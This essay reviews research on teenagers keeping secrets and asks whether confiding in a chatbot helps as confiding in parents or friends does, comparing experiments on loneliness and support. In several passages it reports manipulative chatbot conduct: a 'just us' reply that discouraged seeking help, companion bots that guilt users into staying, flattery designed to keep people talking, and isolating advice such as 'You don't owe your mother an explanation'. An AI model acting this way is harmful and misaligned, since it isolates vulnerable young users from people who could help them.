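Surveys taken every year or two can't detect changes that happen within days. Bianchi, Greenaway and colleagues (2024) point out that most research on secrets relies on people's memories of the past few weeks or month. According to Slepian, when the team instead questioned people every two hours, a bad mood made it more likely that someone's mind would later wander to a secret. Distress and brooding may therefore worsen each other over hours, even if depression at 13 doesn't predict secrecy at 14.

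An unhappy home could also cause both secrecy and distress. Finkenauer and colleagues note that teenagers who get on badly with their parents hide more from them. Slepian cites similar evidence that, among couples, dwelling on a secret appeared to be a symptom of a poor relationship rather than its cause.

A pattern found by comparing teenagers may also not hold for one teenager over time. If secretive teenagers are gloomier on average because they tend to have colder parents, a particular girl might feel no worse in the months when she hides more than usual. The Dutch and 12-culture studies accounted for how depressed or secretive each teenager had been earlier, but this does not fully separate lasting differences between teenagers from changes within each one.

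Researchers can separate differences between teenagers from changes within each teenager by estimating each one's usual level of secrecy and then studying departures from it. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (2025) took this approach to social media use and depression. It found that the teenagers who consistently used social media most were not consistently the most depressed, and then examined year-to-year changes. A similar analysis of private secrets would be more informative than another comparison of secretive and open teenagers.

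Even then, individual teenagers could differ widely from the average. The diary study *The Link between Parental Support and Adolescent Negative Mood in Daily Life* found that the average teenager felt worse on days when their parents seemed less supportive. This effect was stronger for teenagers with more depressive symptoms and for those who felt that their parents respected their privacy. Keeping a secret may likewise trouble some teenagers far more than others.

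A secret that a teenager has told no one is therefore a reasonable warning sign, and keeping it is probably a burden in itself. The best evidence for the burden is the comparison between teenagers who confided and those who did not, but that comparison was not an experiment.

### Is a secret told only to a chatbot still private?

A girl who has told only ChatGPT about a kiss still has a private secret by definition, but how she will feel afterwards depends on why confiding helps.

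One possibility is that the relief comes from putting the secret into words. Frijns and colleagues cite research in which people who expressed stressful experiences had better physical and mental health. Some of that research was about writing, which needs no listener. If putting a secret into words is enough, telling it to a chatbot or writing it in a diary should have the same effect as sharing it with a person.

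The other possibility is that relief comes from being known and helped by someone. Researchers who study secrets reported in Scientific American that people who confided a secret still had to conceal it from others just as often, but their minds wandered to it less. The benefit came from the conversation that followed, in which people often received sympathy and advice. Revealing the secret was not enough by itself. If this explanation is right, a secret that no person knows should remain a burden.

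However, a chatbot can also offer sympathy and advice. Being "known and helped by someone" usually involves both getting a helpful reply and having another person know the secret. A teenager who confides in a chatbot can get the reply without another person knowing. Whether they should feel better therefore depends on which of the two brings relief.

| What brings the relief | Writing in a diary | Telling a chatbot | Telling a trusted person |
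|---|---|---|---|
| Putting it into words | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Getting a helpful reply | Does not help | Helps | Helps |
| Another person knowing | Does not help | Does not help | Helps |

All three could contribute, and they might affect different things. For instance, a good reply could improve a girl's mood tonight, but she could still be as lonely next month unless a person knows her secret.

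How a confidant responds also matters. Slepian reports that people prefer to confide in someone who is compassionate but also assertive enough to push them to do something useful. Chatbots are good at sounding compassionate, but one that readily agrees with its user is less likely to push. One that recommends keeping a problem "just us" discourages the user from seeking help elsewhere.

Some teenagers may feel that a chatbot knows them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* describes a standard theory that people grow close when they share something personal and the response makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. In a Common Sense Media survey cited in Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026), one in four young people who had discussed social and emotional troubles with AI sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people did.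 For them, telling the chatbot may feel much like sharing a secret.

But people often confide in a chatbot because it won't tell anyone, which also means the secret stays private. In interviews for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026), one Replika user said "there's no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". Etzioni, in *What kids tell chatbots but not you*, similarly attributes young people's silence to what they expect adults to do if they find out.

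### Comparing chatbots with people

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues tested several versions of a chatbot in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). According to Knowledge at Wharton, a single 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic version reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. A helpful version without empathy had a small effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. People typed to all three, so typing alone doesn't seem to have been enough to reduce loneliness, although they may have had less to say to the useless one.

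People may also feel safer with a machine. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, ran six studies with 3,341 American adults who received support after minor upsets such as a rude remark. Those who got support from AI, or believed they had, worried less that the helper would think badly of them, and felt better as a result. The researchers measured this immediately afterwards and did not study serious troubles. Less fear may not lead people to confide more intimate things. In *Digital Confessions*, an experiment with 286 people, those who talked to a chatbot rated their disclosures as no more intimate than those who talked to a human did.

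Whether people want to talk to a chatbot matters too. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked adults to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a person or an AI. They then randomly assigned participants to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of preference. The AI got better ratings than the human listener only from people who had wanted an AI. A teenager who turns to a chatbot because everyone else is asleep may therefore get less from it than surveys of willing users suggest.

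Two studies suggest that a human listener offers something more. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026), AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. People evidently cared about who they thought was replying as well as how good the replies were.

The other study, *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* by Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), comes closest to the comparison in the table. They randomly assigned 296 first-year university students to text an unfamiliar fellow student, chat with a supportive chatbot called Sam or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, students felt less bad after talking to Sam than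 after writing in the journal. But only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Sam didn't reduce loneliness any more than the journal did, although it expressed more empathy than the human partners.

This fits the idea that a helpful reply lifts a person's mood while only human contact reduces loneliness. It isn't conclusive, because the students were making conversation and may not have revealed any secrets, and a one-sentence journal entry is a weak test of what writing can do. The result is still relevant because the students were close in age to older teenagers, and loneliness is one of the problems that accompanied private secrets in the Dutch surveys.

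Frequent personal conversations with AI may make people lonelier. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness*, asked a randomly chosen half of 12,365 French adults to have at least one such conversation a day for 28 days. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that this half enjoyed the conversations but ended up lonelier and less satisfied with life than the group that carried on as usual. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Fréget suggested that some conversations may prolong brooding, which confiding in a person seems to reduce.

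*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) tested the reverse. The 306 people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the 319 who kept using it, and they spent more time with others. Neither experiment isolates the effect of confiding in AI, since giving up AI also removes help with tasks such as recipes and spreadsheets. But they suggest that time with a chatbot can displace time with people.

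Shi and colleagues found signs that trust can shift as well. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked with an AI for about five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences for discussing personal matters shifted away from people and towards AI, but only when the conversations had been personal. So a girl who tells a chatbot her secret may become less inclined to tell her sister later. In Frijns and Finkenauer's study, telling someone later was associated with improvement.

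Surveys of existing users are harder to interpret. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being if they also disclosed a lot, but only on one of the study's three measures of companionship. Of the conversations with a lot of disclosure, 61% concerned emotional distress and 18% concerned suicidal thoughts, so many of these users were probably unhappy already. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults that suggests a loop in which lonely people sought company from chatbots and may have become lonelier as a result.

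On current evidence, telling a chatbot a secret probably feels like sharing it with a person that evening, but over the following weeks its effects are probably more like those of keeping the secret. This is an inference from studies in which nearly all the participants were adults, and none of the studies selected people for having a secret they had told no one.

### A study that would decide it

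Researchers could recruit teenagers who say they have a secret they've never told anyone, and randomly assign them to four groups. The first would write about the secret privately for several days. The second would discuss it with a chatbot, and the third would discuss it by text with a trained listener who had the same instructions as the chatbot. The fourth would get help choosing someone they already trust and planning what to say, because telling a stranger may help less than telling someone close to them. Adults with secrets they've never told should go through the same procedure, so that the study can show whether teenagers respond differently.

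The researchers would ask the teenagers several times a day, for two weeks, how they felt and whether their minds had wandered to the secret. They would measure loneliness and depressed mood at the start, after two weeks and after six months, the interval that Frijns and Finkenauer used. If the chatbot group did as well as the group that had told a person, this would suggest that telling a chatbot has much the same effect as telling a person. If the chatbot group did no better than the group that wrote alone, and both did worse than the group that had told a person, this would suggest that telling a chatbot has much the same effect as keeping the secret. The differences may be small, and the study would need about 400 teenagers in each group to reliably detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation.

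Some secrets would involve abuse or suicidal thoughts, so the researchers would have to explain beforehand what they could not keep confidential. Teenagers with the most serious secrets might then refuse to take part in the study, and the researchers would learn least about those at greatest risk.

The researchers should also record which teenagers had told another person their secret by the end of the study. A chatbot might benefit a girl mainly by helping her work out how to tell her sister, and her loneliness score alone would not show that.

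## The wish for independence and the appeal of advice from a machine

Parents remain an important source of support throughout adolescence, as Finkenauer and colleagues point out, and they are usually the nearest people to tell. But asking a parent for advice often has consequences. A mother who hears about a quarrel may ring the other girl's mother, forbid a visit or ask about it again at dinner. A chatbot can't do any of that, which may be a large part of its appeal to a teenager who wants to run her own life.

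### Two meanings of autonomy

Psychologists have used "autonomy" to mean both independence from one's parents and acting by one's own choice. A person can have one without the other. A boy who skips school because his friends expect it is independent of his parents, but he may not be doing what he would choose. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, in *A Historical Overview of the Field*, observe that if autonomy simply meant independence, delinquency would count as a form of it. They instead describe growing up as a process in which parents gradually hand control to the child.

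The American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, an account of human motivation centred on choice. They argue that people need to feel competent, close to others and free to choose what they do. Pressure makes people feel less free, but help does not. A teenager may therefore welcome advice from a father, a friend or a machine, but resent the same advice if it feels like an order.

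### What teenagers regard as their own business

Teenagers accept their parents' authority on some issues and reject it on others. The American psychologist Judith Smetana has used social domain theory to study which issues fall into each group. Smetana, Ahmad and Wray-Lake (2015), in *Iraqi, Syrian, and Palestinian Refugee Adolescents' Beliefs About Parental Authority Legitimacy*, describe four kinds of issue. The confidences in the table are invented examples.

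| Kind of issue | What it concerns | What a girl might tell a chatbot | Do teenagers generally accept parents' authority over it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Other people's welfare, rights and fair treatment | She spread a cruel rumour | Yes |
| Conventional | Social rules that could have been different | She got into trouble for using a teacher's first name | Yes |
| Prudential | Her own health and safety | She has started smoking | Yes |
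| Personal | Her body, privacy, tastes and choices | She has a crush on a classmate | No |

In *Parenting and Adolescent Information Management from the Social-Cognitive Domain Theory Perspective*, Smetana (2024) describes personal matters as essential to developing autonomy and an identity. A girl who decides whom she likes and how she dresses is partly working out who she is. Parental control over such matters seems to offend teenagers most. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe an experiment in which American teenagers read about parents who exercised moderate or high control over personal matters or safety. The teenagers saw highly controlling parents as intrusive, and judged them most harshly when the control concerned personal matters.

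Arguments between parents and teenagers often start because they classify the same issue differently. Suppose a 15-year-old girl has fallen out with her best friend, who has a 19-year-old boyfriend and spends every weekend at his parties. The girl is wondering whether she is jealous, whether to apologise and what to write. Her mother would probably focus on the parties, which she would see as a safety issue, and might make a rule about them. If the girl asks a chatbot to help with the message, the conversation can stay on the friendship.

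Much of what teenagers confide in chatbots seems to be personal in this sense. The RAND survey covered feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and the boy in Hopelab's interviews wanted to calm down before a soccer match. Most teenagers would consider such feelings their own business, even if they were happy to discuss them.

The theory is weaker at explaining the most dangerous confidences, such as suicidal thoughts, because teenagers generally accept that their parents have a say in matters of safety. The Center for Research and Outreach's *Disclosure and Secrecy in Adolescent-Parent Relationships* summarises a 2006 survey by Smetana and others of 275 American teenagers and their parents. Both groups thought teenagers had more of a duty to tell their parents about health and safety than about how they spent their money or free time. So a teenager who hides suicidal thoughts probably has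 reasons beyond keeping a personal matter private, possibly shame or fear of how people will react. The wish for independence could still contribute indirectly, if a teenager who is used to telling a chatbot about friendship troubles turns to it again when in danger.

Which issues count as personal also varies between countries. Smetana and colleagues cite research in which Japanese teenagers treated the choice of friends as a safety issue, while Americans usually treat it as personal. Their own study covered 883 young refugees in Jordan, most of them aged 14 to 16, from cultures that strongly value obedience to parents. These teenagers also distinguished personal issues from other issues. The older ones granted their parents less authority over personal issues than the younger ones did, but more over safety.

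### What parents know

Most of what parents know about a teenager's life is what the teenager tells them. Researchers used to assume that this knowledge came from parents' efforts to keep track. They measured this "monitoring" by asking how much parents knew, so a father whose daughter told him everything would have looked vigilant. In a 2000 study of Swedish 14-year-olds, the psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr measured monitoring and disclosure separately, covering how often parents asked questions, what rules they set and how much the teenagers told them. Aks, Schwarz-Torres and colleagues (2025) recount in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?* that what teenagers told their parents predicted the parents' knowledge more strongly than monitoring did.

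Stattin and Kerr called this disclosure voluntary, but Tilton-Weaver and Marshall point out that only one of Stattin and Kerr's questions asked whether the teenagers were willing to tell. A boy who says where he has been so that his father won't take his phone would have counted as open. The finding therefore shows that parents depend on what teenagers tell them, but not that teenagers tell them freely. Parents may also not know how much they are missing. In the 2006 American survey, teenagers told their mothers more than their fathers, but less than the mothers believed.

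Teenagers keep talking to their parents, though older ones do so slightly less. In *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Early Adolescent Depressive Symptoms*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) compared more than 11,000 Chinese pupils in two groups, aged about 13 and about 15. On a scale from 5 to 15, the average score for discussing school, friends, feelings and troubles with their mothers was 11.06 in the younger group and 10.75 in the older. With fathers, it was 9.88 and 9.45.

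Another study, *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control as Predictors* (Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026), examined what makes teenagers tell their parents less. The researchers followed 1,215 teenagers in eight countries, including Sweden, the United States, Kenya and Thailand, questioning them at about ages 13, 15 and 16. They asked how often parents enquired about the teenagers' lives and whether the teenagers needed permission to go out. They also asked about psychological control, which means pressuring a child through guilt or by withdrawing affection, and whether teenagers felt overcontrolled, meaning that they thought their parents wanted to control whatever they did.

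Teenagers who felt more overcontrolled at 15 told their parents less at 16, even after the researchers accounted for earlier disclosure. Those who had reported more psychological control at 13 were more likely to feel overcontrolled at 15. Parents' questions and rules did not predict a stronger feeling of overcontrol or less disclosure. The researchers found no difference in these patterns between the more individualistic and more collectivistic countries.

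Whether parents' questions encouraged teenagers to talk depended on how the researchers measured disclosure. The full measure combined three items about telling parents things with two about hiding things from them, and on this measure, asking questions had no effect over time. When the researchers used only the three items about telling, parents who asked more questions heard somewhat more at the next survey (standardised coefficients of 0.11 and 0.09). Teenagers whose parents asked more at 13 also saw their parents as warmer at 15. So a mother who asks about her daughter's day probably isn't driving her towards a chatbot.

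These effects are small, with a simple correlation of only −0.10 between feeling overcontrolled at 15 and telling parents things at 16. The teenagers also supplied all the answers, and one who is annoyed with their parents may both describe them as controlling and tell them little. Overcontrol can therefore explain only a small part of why teenagers look for other confidants.

The effect of parents' questions may also depend on the family. *The Role of the Family's Emotional Climate* (Kapetanovic and Skoog, 2020) surveyed 1,515 Swedish teenagers at about 13 and again at 14. Parents' questions had a better effect on later behaviour in families where the teenagers felt close to their parents and not overly controlled. In these families, teenagers with emotional problems were also more open with their parents. Teenagers who have emotional problems and don't feel close to their parents may therefore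 have the most reason to confide in a chatbot, to compensate for the closeness they lack at home.

Some teenagers would like their parents to pay more attention. In *Do Parents Meet Adolescents' Monitoring Standards?*, a survey of 519 people aged 12 to 17, between 5.5% and 25.8% thought their parents should keep track of them more, depending on the subject, and similar shares wanted less. Those who wanted more monitoring told their parents less and took more risks than those who were content with the amount they had. A chatbot that asks a girl how her day went could appeal to her because nobody at home asks, rather than because she wants to be left alone.

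### Trading parents for friends

Teenagers who rely less on their parents don't necessarily rely more on themselves. A girl who stops asking her mother what to wear may start asking her friends. Steinberg and Silverberg (1986) surveyed 865 people aged 10 to 16 about their emotional autonomy from their parents, resistance to pressure from friends and sense of self-reliance. The results cast doubt on the idea that autonomy is a single trait that appears the same way everywhere. They concluded that for most young people, entering adolescence means trading dependence on parents for dependence on friends more than simply becoming more autonomous.

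Ryan and Lynch (1989), in *Emotional autonomy versus detachment*, objected that the questions about emotional autonomy measured detachment instead. Among 148 young adolescents, those who scored higher had poorer attachments to their parents, though not to their friends. Among 193 high school students, those who scored higher felt more rejected by their parents, but the scores were only weakly related to whether the parents supported their independence. If Ryan and Lynch are right, some of the apparent trade reflects teenagers feeling let down at home rather than an ordinary stage of growing up.

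Strict parenting may push children further towards their peers. Fuligni and Eccles (1993), in *Perceived Parent-Child Relationships and Early Adolescents' Orientation Toward Peers*, surveyed 1,771 children. Those who thought their parents had not relaxed their control as they grew older were more likely to go to extremes to keep friends, such as by neglecting schoolwork or breaking rules. Those who had little say in family decisions were also more likely to go to friends for advice. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since parents may become stricter when a child starts breaking rules to please friends. Children with uninvolved parents also turn more towards their peers, according to *Transitions Into Underage and Problem Drinking*, a review of research on ages 10 to 15.

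Psychological control by parents may also make friendship harder. The Society for Research in Child Development describes a study in which teenagers who experienced more of it at 13 later had more trouble forming friendships and romantic relationships that balanced closeness with independence. A teenager in this position might avoid confiding in their parents and find friendships difficult too.

Most of this research compares teenagers with one another, so it can't show that they are easier to influence than adults. In *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, Knoll, Magis-Weinberg and colleagues (2015) did compare age groups, from late childhood to adulthood. They asked 563 people to rate how risky everyday situations were, showed them ratings from either teenagers or adults, and asked them to rate the situations again. People of all ages moved towards the ratings they had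 seen, but the effect weakened with age. Only young adolescents were influenced more by teenagers' ratings than by adults' ratings.

This is some evidence that younger people are more easily swayed by other people's opinions. But the ratings came from people rather than a machine, and changing a number on a scale is much less serious than deciding whether to tell one's mother something.

### Why a chatbot's advice may feel different

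None of these studies involved a chatbot, so applying them to AI requires inference. A chatbot has no authority over a teenager. If the girl with the quarrel asks it whether to apologise, it can't ground her for what she reveals about the parties, and she can ignore the answer, ask again or close the window. If she follows the advice, she is likely to feel that she made the decision herself.

This freedom should matter more to teenagers than to adults. A mother can often stop her 15-year-old from seeing a boyfriend, but a woman of 35 can listen to her mother's opinion of her boyfriend and ignore it. Adults may have other reasons to prefer a machine, such as embarrassment, but few have to worry that the person they ask for advice will punish them.

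A chatbot will also explain its advice for as long as a teenager keeps asking, while many parents lose patience after a few questions. In *Parenting Styles and Parent–Adolescent Relationships*, teenagers whose parents explained their rules and listened to objections were more likely to regard their parents' authority as legitimate.

However, the absence of a watching adult has a drawback. Aks and colleagues argue that parents' attention can affect behaviour even when parents learn nothing new from it, for example by reminding a teenager of what they expect. In the three studies they found that tested this, parents' knowledge accounted for at most about a third of the link between monitoring and how teenagers fared. Teenagers don't get that reminder in a conversation no parent will ever ask about, which is partly why the conversation feels free.

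The girl may also feel free to choose without choosing well, or even choosing for herself. A chatbot that agrees with her may mostly be restating her own opinion in better prose. It may also discourage her from confiding in people, using words that sound like respect for her independence. Telling her "You don't owe your mother an explanation" is isolating behaviour, but it agrees with what many teenagers already believe about personal matters, so she would probably find it more persuasive than a plain instruction to keep quiet.

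A companion chatbot that pleads with teenagers to stay could drive them away. Trying to make a user feel guilty for leaving is close to what psychologists call psychological control in parents. If teenagers respond to the chatbot as they did to their parents in the study by Selçuk and colleagues, they will come to feel controlled and confide in it less. They can also leave a chatbot far more easily than they can leave home. On this reasoning, a chatbot's attempts to isolate teenagers are most effective when they don't feel like pressure.

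Relying on a chatbot could become another trade like the one Steinberg and Silverberg described. Suppose the girl asks it whether to apologise, then what to write, then how to answer her friend's reply. By the third quarrel she may not want to send anything without checking first. She no longer needs her mother's approval, but she isn't using her own judgment much either. The same could happen with friends, and plenty of teenagers consult a whole group before sending one message. But friends disagree, which forces her to choose between their opinions, whereas if the chatbot is her only adviser, she has nothing to compare its advice with.

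Convenience could explain much of why teenagers confide in chatbots, perhaps more than the wish for independence does, since chatbots are available at midnight, when parents are usually asleep. If the wish for independence matters, teenagers should prefer chatbots to their parents most strongly for personal matters and less for questions of safety. Those who feel overcontrolled should also confide in chatbots more than others do, even when their parents are available. If neither pattern appears, convenience is the better explanation.

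### Can a chatbot help a teenager think for herself?

A chatbot might instead support autonomy by helping a teenager prepare to talk to someone. A girl who is failing maths and afraid to tell her father could use it to work out what she wants from him, such as a tutor or permission to drop a class, and to practise her first sentence. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe how teenagers already decide what to tell their parents, how much and when, sometimes because they want their parents' support. Preparing with a chatbot would leave those decisions with the girl.

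Taking advice from a machine may not always be a form of dependence. Teenagers may not need to discuss some personal matters with anyone else afterwards. A girl who thinks through with a chatbot whether she still likes a boy, and then decides, has acted autonomously even if she tells nobody else. But if she is in danger, a clear decision isn't enough, because she may need someone who can act.

It is less clear that preparation usually leads to a conversation with a person. Once the girl has a sympathetic reply and a sensible plan, telling her father may seem less urgent. The adults in the four-week study by Shi and colleagues shifted towards AI for personal matters, but they weren't preparing to talk to anyone, so the result doesn't rule out that a chatbot could help someone prepare for such a conversation and go on to have it.

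The chatbot supports the girl's autonomy if it asks what she thinks, mentions what her father might reasonably say and leaves the choice to her. It does less for her autonomy if it gives her a verdict and a message to copy, and it undermines her autonomy if it suggests that he won't understand. A single reply can both support and undermine autonomy, as ChatGPT's "just us" reply to Adam Raine did.

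Her father's reaction matters too. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall note that parents' anger does not seem to help when teenagers admit to misconduct. If the girl prepares carefully and her father shouts at her anyway, she will probably take her next problem only to the chatbot.

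## What a friend does with a confidence that a chatbot does not

A girl whose father shouts when she confides in him can usually tell her friends instead, and by her mid-teens she probably tells them more than she tells him anyway. A chatbot that becomes her only confidant is therefore more likely to replace a friend than a parent, and friends do several things with a secret besides listening to it.

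### How friends become the main confidants

In *Age and Sex Differences in Perceptions of Networks of Personal Relationships* (1992), Furman and Buhrmester asked 549 American schoolchildren and university students to rate the important people in their lives on seven kinds of support, including affection, practical help, companionship and intimacy. They averaged the seven ratings into a single score from 1 to 5.

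| Source of support | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | Age 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother (girls' ratings) | 3.90 | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.61 |
| Mother (boys' ratings) | 3.91 | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.26 |
| Closest friend of the same sex | 3.41 | 3.61 | 3.57 | 3.37 |
| Boyfriend or girlfriend | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.19 | 3.50 |

Parents were children's main source of support at age 9, shared that place with friends at 12 and had fallen behind them by 15. This happened more because support from parents fell than because support from friends rose. Only two of the seven kinds of support from friends, intimacy and affection, were clearly higher at 12 and 15 than at 9. So the main change in friendship seems to be that children grow closer to their friends and confide in them more, while friends' practical help stays much the same.

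In Buhrmester and Furman's *The development of companionship and intimacy* (1987), parents were important confidants for the youngest children but less so for young adolescents, and girls looked for intimate conversation with friends earlier than boys did.

Friends appeal to teenagers partly because they are equals. Finkenauer and colleagues describe friends as giving and receiving care about equally over time, whereas parents mostly give it and hold more of the power. Friends are also going through puberty at about the same time, which makes some subjects easier to raise with them than with a father.

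Furman and Buhrmester surveyed different people at each age, most of them white and fairly well off, long before teenagers had smartphones. But a recent Finnish study suggests that teenagers still confide in friends. In *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents’ Social Networks*, Malamut and Andrews (2026) asked 579 pupils, aged 14 on average, which classmates they talked to about their problems or feelings. About 78% named at least one, and nearly all the classmates they named were friends. However, the pupils confided in only about 40% of their friends in the class. Some of the 22% who named nobody may have had a confidant outside the class.

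### Confiding in return

When a girl tells her best friend about a row at home, the friend may answer with something equally awkward about her own family. Each then has a secret to keep for the other. Finkenauer and colleagues found that some of the secrets Dutch teenagers were keeping were ones their friends had told them.

This exchange seems to strengthen friendships. In *Adolescent social learning within supportive friendships*, Costello, Pettit and colleagues (2024) followed 184 young Americans from age 13 to 29. Teenagers who confided a lot in one year reported a bigger improvement in their friendship the next year than the researchers expected. A good friendship in one year also preceded more confiding in the next. The researchers looked at changes within each teenager, so open people having better friends can't alone explain the result.

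Confiding isn't always mutual, even between friends. Malamut and Andrews looked at 690 cases in which one pupil named another participant as someone they talked to about problems. The other pupil named them back in only 63% of cases. A girl may confide in a classmate who takes her own troubles to someone else.

Much of this comparison is inferred from how friendships work, because nobody has studied all these parts of friendship with chatbots. A chatbot has no troubles of its own to confide. A companion chatbot can make some up, and a teenage girl may be moved by a character's tragic childhood. But the character risks nothing by telling her, because she can't hurt it by repeating the story at school. Talking to it can give her practice in telling secrets but not in keeping someone else's.

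A friend also needs help, sometimes at a bad time. The girl may have to listen to a friend cry about a boy on the evening before an exam. This is tiring, but it teaches her to comfort someone, and she may feel more confident when she finds that she can. Furman and Buhrmester included looking after the other person among the seven kinds of support they measured, so they treated giving care as something a relationship offers.

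Some companion chatbots pretend to need the user, as in the goodbyes De Freitas and colleagues collected. The only help the user can give is to stay in the conversation, and nobody is better off whether she stays or leaves.

Some teenagers find a chatbot useful because they can confide in it without owing anything in return. A girl who is badly depressed may not have the energy to ask how her friend's week went. Another may have talked about her parents' divorce so often that she is embarrassed to bring it up with her friends again.

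### Disagreeing and making up

When a 15-year-old falls out with her best friend, her other friends may tell her that she was rude or that she has been jealous for months, but an agreeable chatbot probably won't. In Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?*, a psychologist who served on an American Psychological Association panel on AI warns that designers use flattery and validation to keep people talking. The psychologist suggests that parents remind teenagers that human relationships are worth having even when they are awkward and messy.

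A friend's disagreement is harder to dismiss than a chatbot's. A girl who has quarrelled with someone can tell a chatbot to be more supportive, or start a new conversation and describe the quarrel differently. If a friend thinks she was unfair, she has to argue, apologise or put up with it.

The quarrel may also teach her something. A University of Virginia article about psychologist Joseph Allen's research describes close teenage friendships as practice in intimacy and negotiating differences. It adds that healthy friendships predict strong romantic relationships in adulthood.

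However, teenagers also argue with people other than their friends. In Furman and Buhrmester's survey, 15-year-olds rated conflict with siblings at 2.69 out of 5, with mothers at 2.30 and with their closest friend at 1.66. A teenager who never argued with a friend would still learn a good deal at home about arguing.

Making up with a friend may be different from making up with a brother, who will be at breakfast the next morning whether or not anyone apologises. A friend may sit with someone else at lunch, so a girl who wants to keep the friendship has to work out what upset her friend and say something about it. A chatbot will apologise at once and go on as before, so she has no relationship to repair.

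### Meeting other people

Friends can introduce each other to new people. A girl who joins her friend's lunch table may meet three more classmates, one of whom could become a confidant over time. A chatbot can usefully suggest that she try the drama club, but it can't go with her on the first day.

For younger teenagers, belonging to a group may matter more than having one close friend. *Adolescent close friendships, self-perceived social acceptance, and peer-rated likeability as predictors* (2024) tested how well friendships and wider acceptance at 13–14 and at 17–18 predicted wellbeing at 28–30, including depression, job satisfaction and physical health. Feeling accepted by other teenagers was the best predictor at the younger ages, while the quality of their close friendship was the best predictor at the older ages.

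If that pattern holds generally, a 13-year-old who talks to a chatbot every lunchtime could miss the chance to feel part of a group, even if the chatbot is an excellent listener. A 17-year-old who does the same may be more likely to miss out on a close friendship.

### What close friendships predict

In *Close Friendship Strength and Broader Peer Group Desirability as Differential Predictors*, Narr, Allen and colleagues (2017) followed 169 young people from age 15 to 25. Those with stronger close friendships in their mid-teens had higher self-worth and fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression by early adulthood, relative to where they had started. Popular teenagers, those whom many others wanted to spend time with, had more social anxiety by early adulthood. This doesn't contradict the finding about acceptance, since a popular teenager may not feel accepted.

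Allen, Costello and colleagues (2024) followed teenagers to age 32 in *Pathways from adolescent close friendship struggles to adult negative affectivity*. Besides the teenagers' own accounts, they used closest friends' ratings of how close the two were and mothers' reports of whether their child had a friend to share really personal thoughts with. Teenagers who had trouble making and keeping close friends were more prone to worry and unhappiness at ages 27 to 32, even after the researchers accounted for earlier symptoms. In another study, Allen, Costello and colleagues found that skill in forming close friendships predicted depressive symptoms up to age 30.

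These results are less independent than they look, because all three studies, and the one on confiding by Costello and colleagues, appear to have followed the same 184 pupils from one middle school in the south-eastern United States. Broader evidence suggests a weaker connection. *Best friends’ and adolescents’ depressive symptoms in early adolescence* cites a review of 233 studies that found small links between young people's friendships and their depressive symptoms, both at the time and later.

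Friendship may also be only part of the explanation. A cheerful, patient 15-year-old is likely to have good friends and to become a fairly contented adult, but might have become one even with worse friends. Researchers can't test this by randomly assigning teenagers to have a best friend for ten years.

The participants also grew up before teenagers could confide in chatbots. The studies therefore suggest what a teenager might lose if a chatbot replaced her friends, but they give no reason to expect harm if she uses a chatbot and keeps her friends.

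### When friends make it worse

A friend who hears a girl's secret may repeat it to half the class, use it against her in a later quarrel, or soon stop inviting her to things. A chatbot won't do any of this. Conversations with it still aren't truly private. UMass Chan Medical School's *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* warns that companies may store them, let staff read them or expose them in a data breach. But to most 14-year-olds, a classmate who gossips is probably the more immediate danger.

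Loyal friends can also do harm by going over the same trouble again and again. The American psychologist Amanda Rose called this co-rumination. Two friends who co-ruminate talk about a problem at great length, return to it when there is nothing new to say, imagine what else might go wrong and dwell on how bad it feels. Two girls are co-ruminating if they spend four evenings discussing what a boy's one-word reply might have meant, but not if one just asks the other for advice on what to write to him.

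Co-rumination can make friends closer and unhappier at the same time. Youth Today's *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination With Friendship and Emotional Adjustment* (2007) summarises a University of Missouri-Columbia study in which co-rumination among girls predicted better friendships but also more depression and anxiety. The better friendships then led to more co-rumination, which predicted more symptoms. Boys who co-ruminated also had better friendships later but did not become more depressed or anxious.

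Other findings on co-rumination are mixed. *Clarifying co-rumination*, a study of 83 girls in early adolescence, found that those who co-ruminated more were more depressed at the time, but co-rumination did not predict how their symptoms changed. *Co‐Rumination as a Moderator Between Best‐Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress* describes research that found two groups of teenagers who co-ruminated a lot and felt well supported, one with more depressive symptoms and the other with fewer.

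The Finnish study helps separate confiding from dwelling on problems. Malamut and Andrews found that pupils who talked to more classmates about their problems had slightly fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression (a standardised coefficient of −0.12), after accounting for how many friends they had. Those who co-ruminated more with these classmates, dwelling on problems together, had more symptoms (0.22). The first result was less reliable, because when the pupils answered again a few weeks later, it held only after adjusting for age and gender. They also note that unhappy teenagers may simply report more co-rumination.

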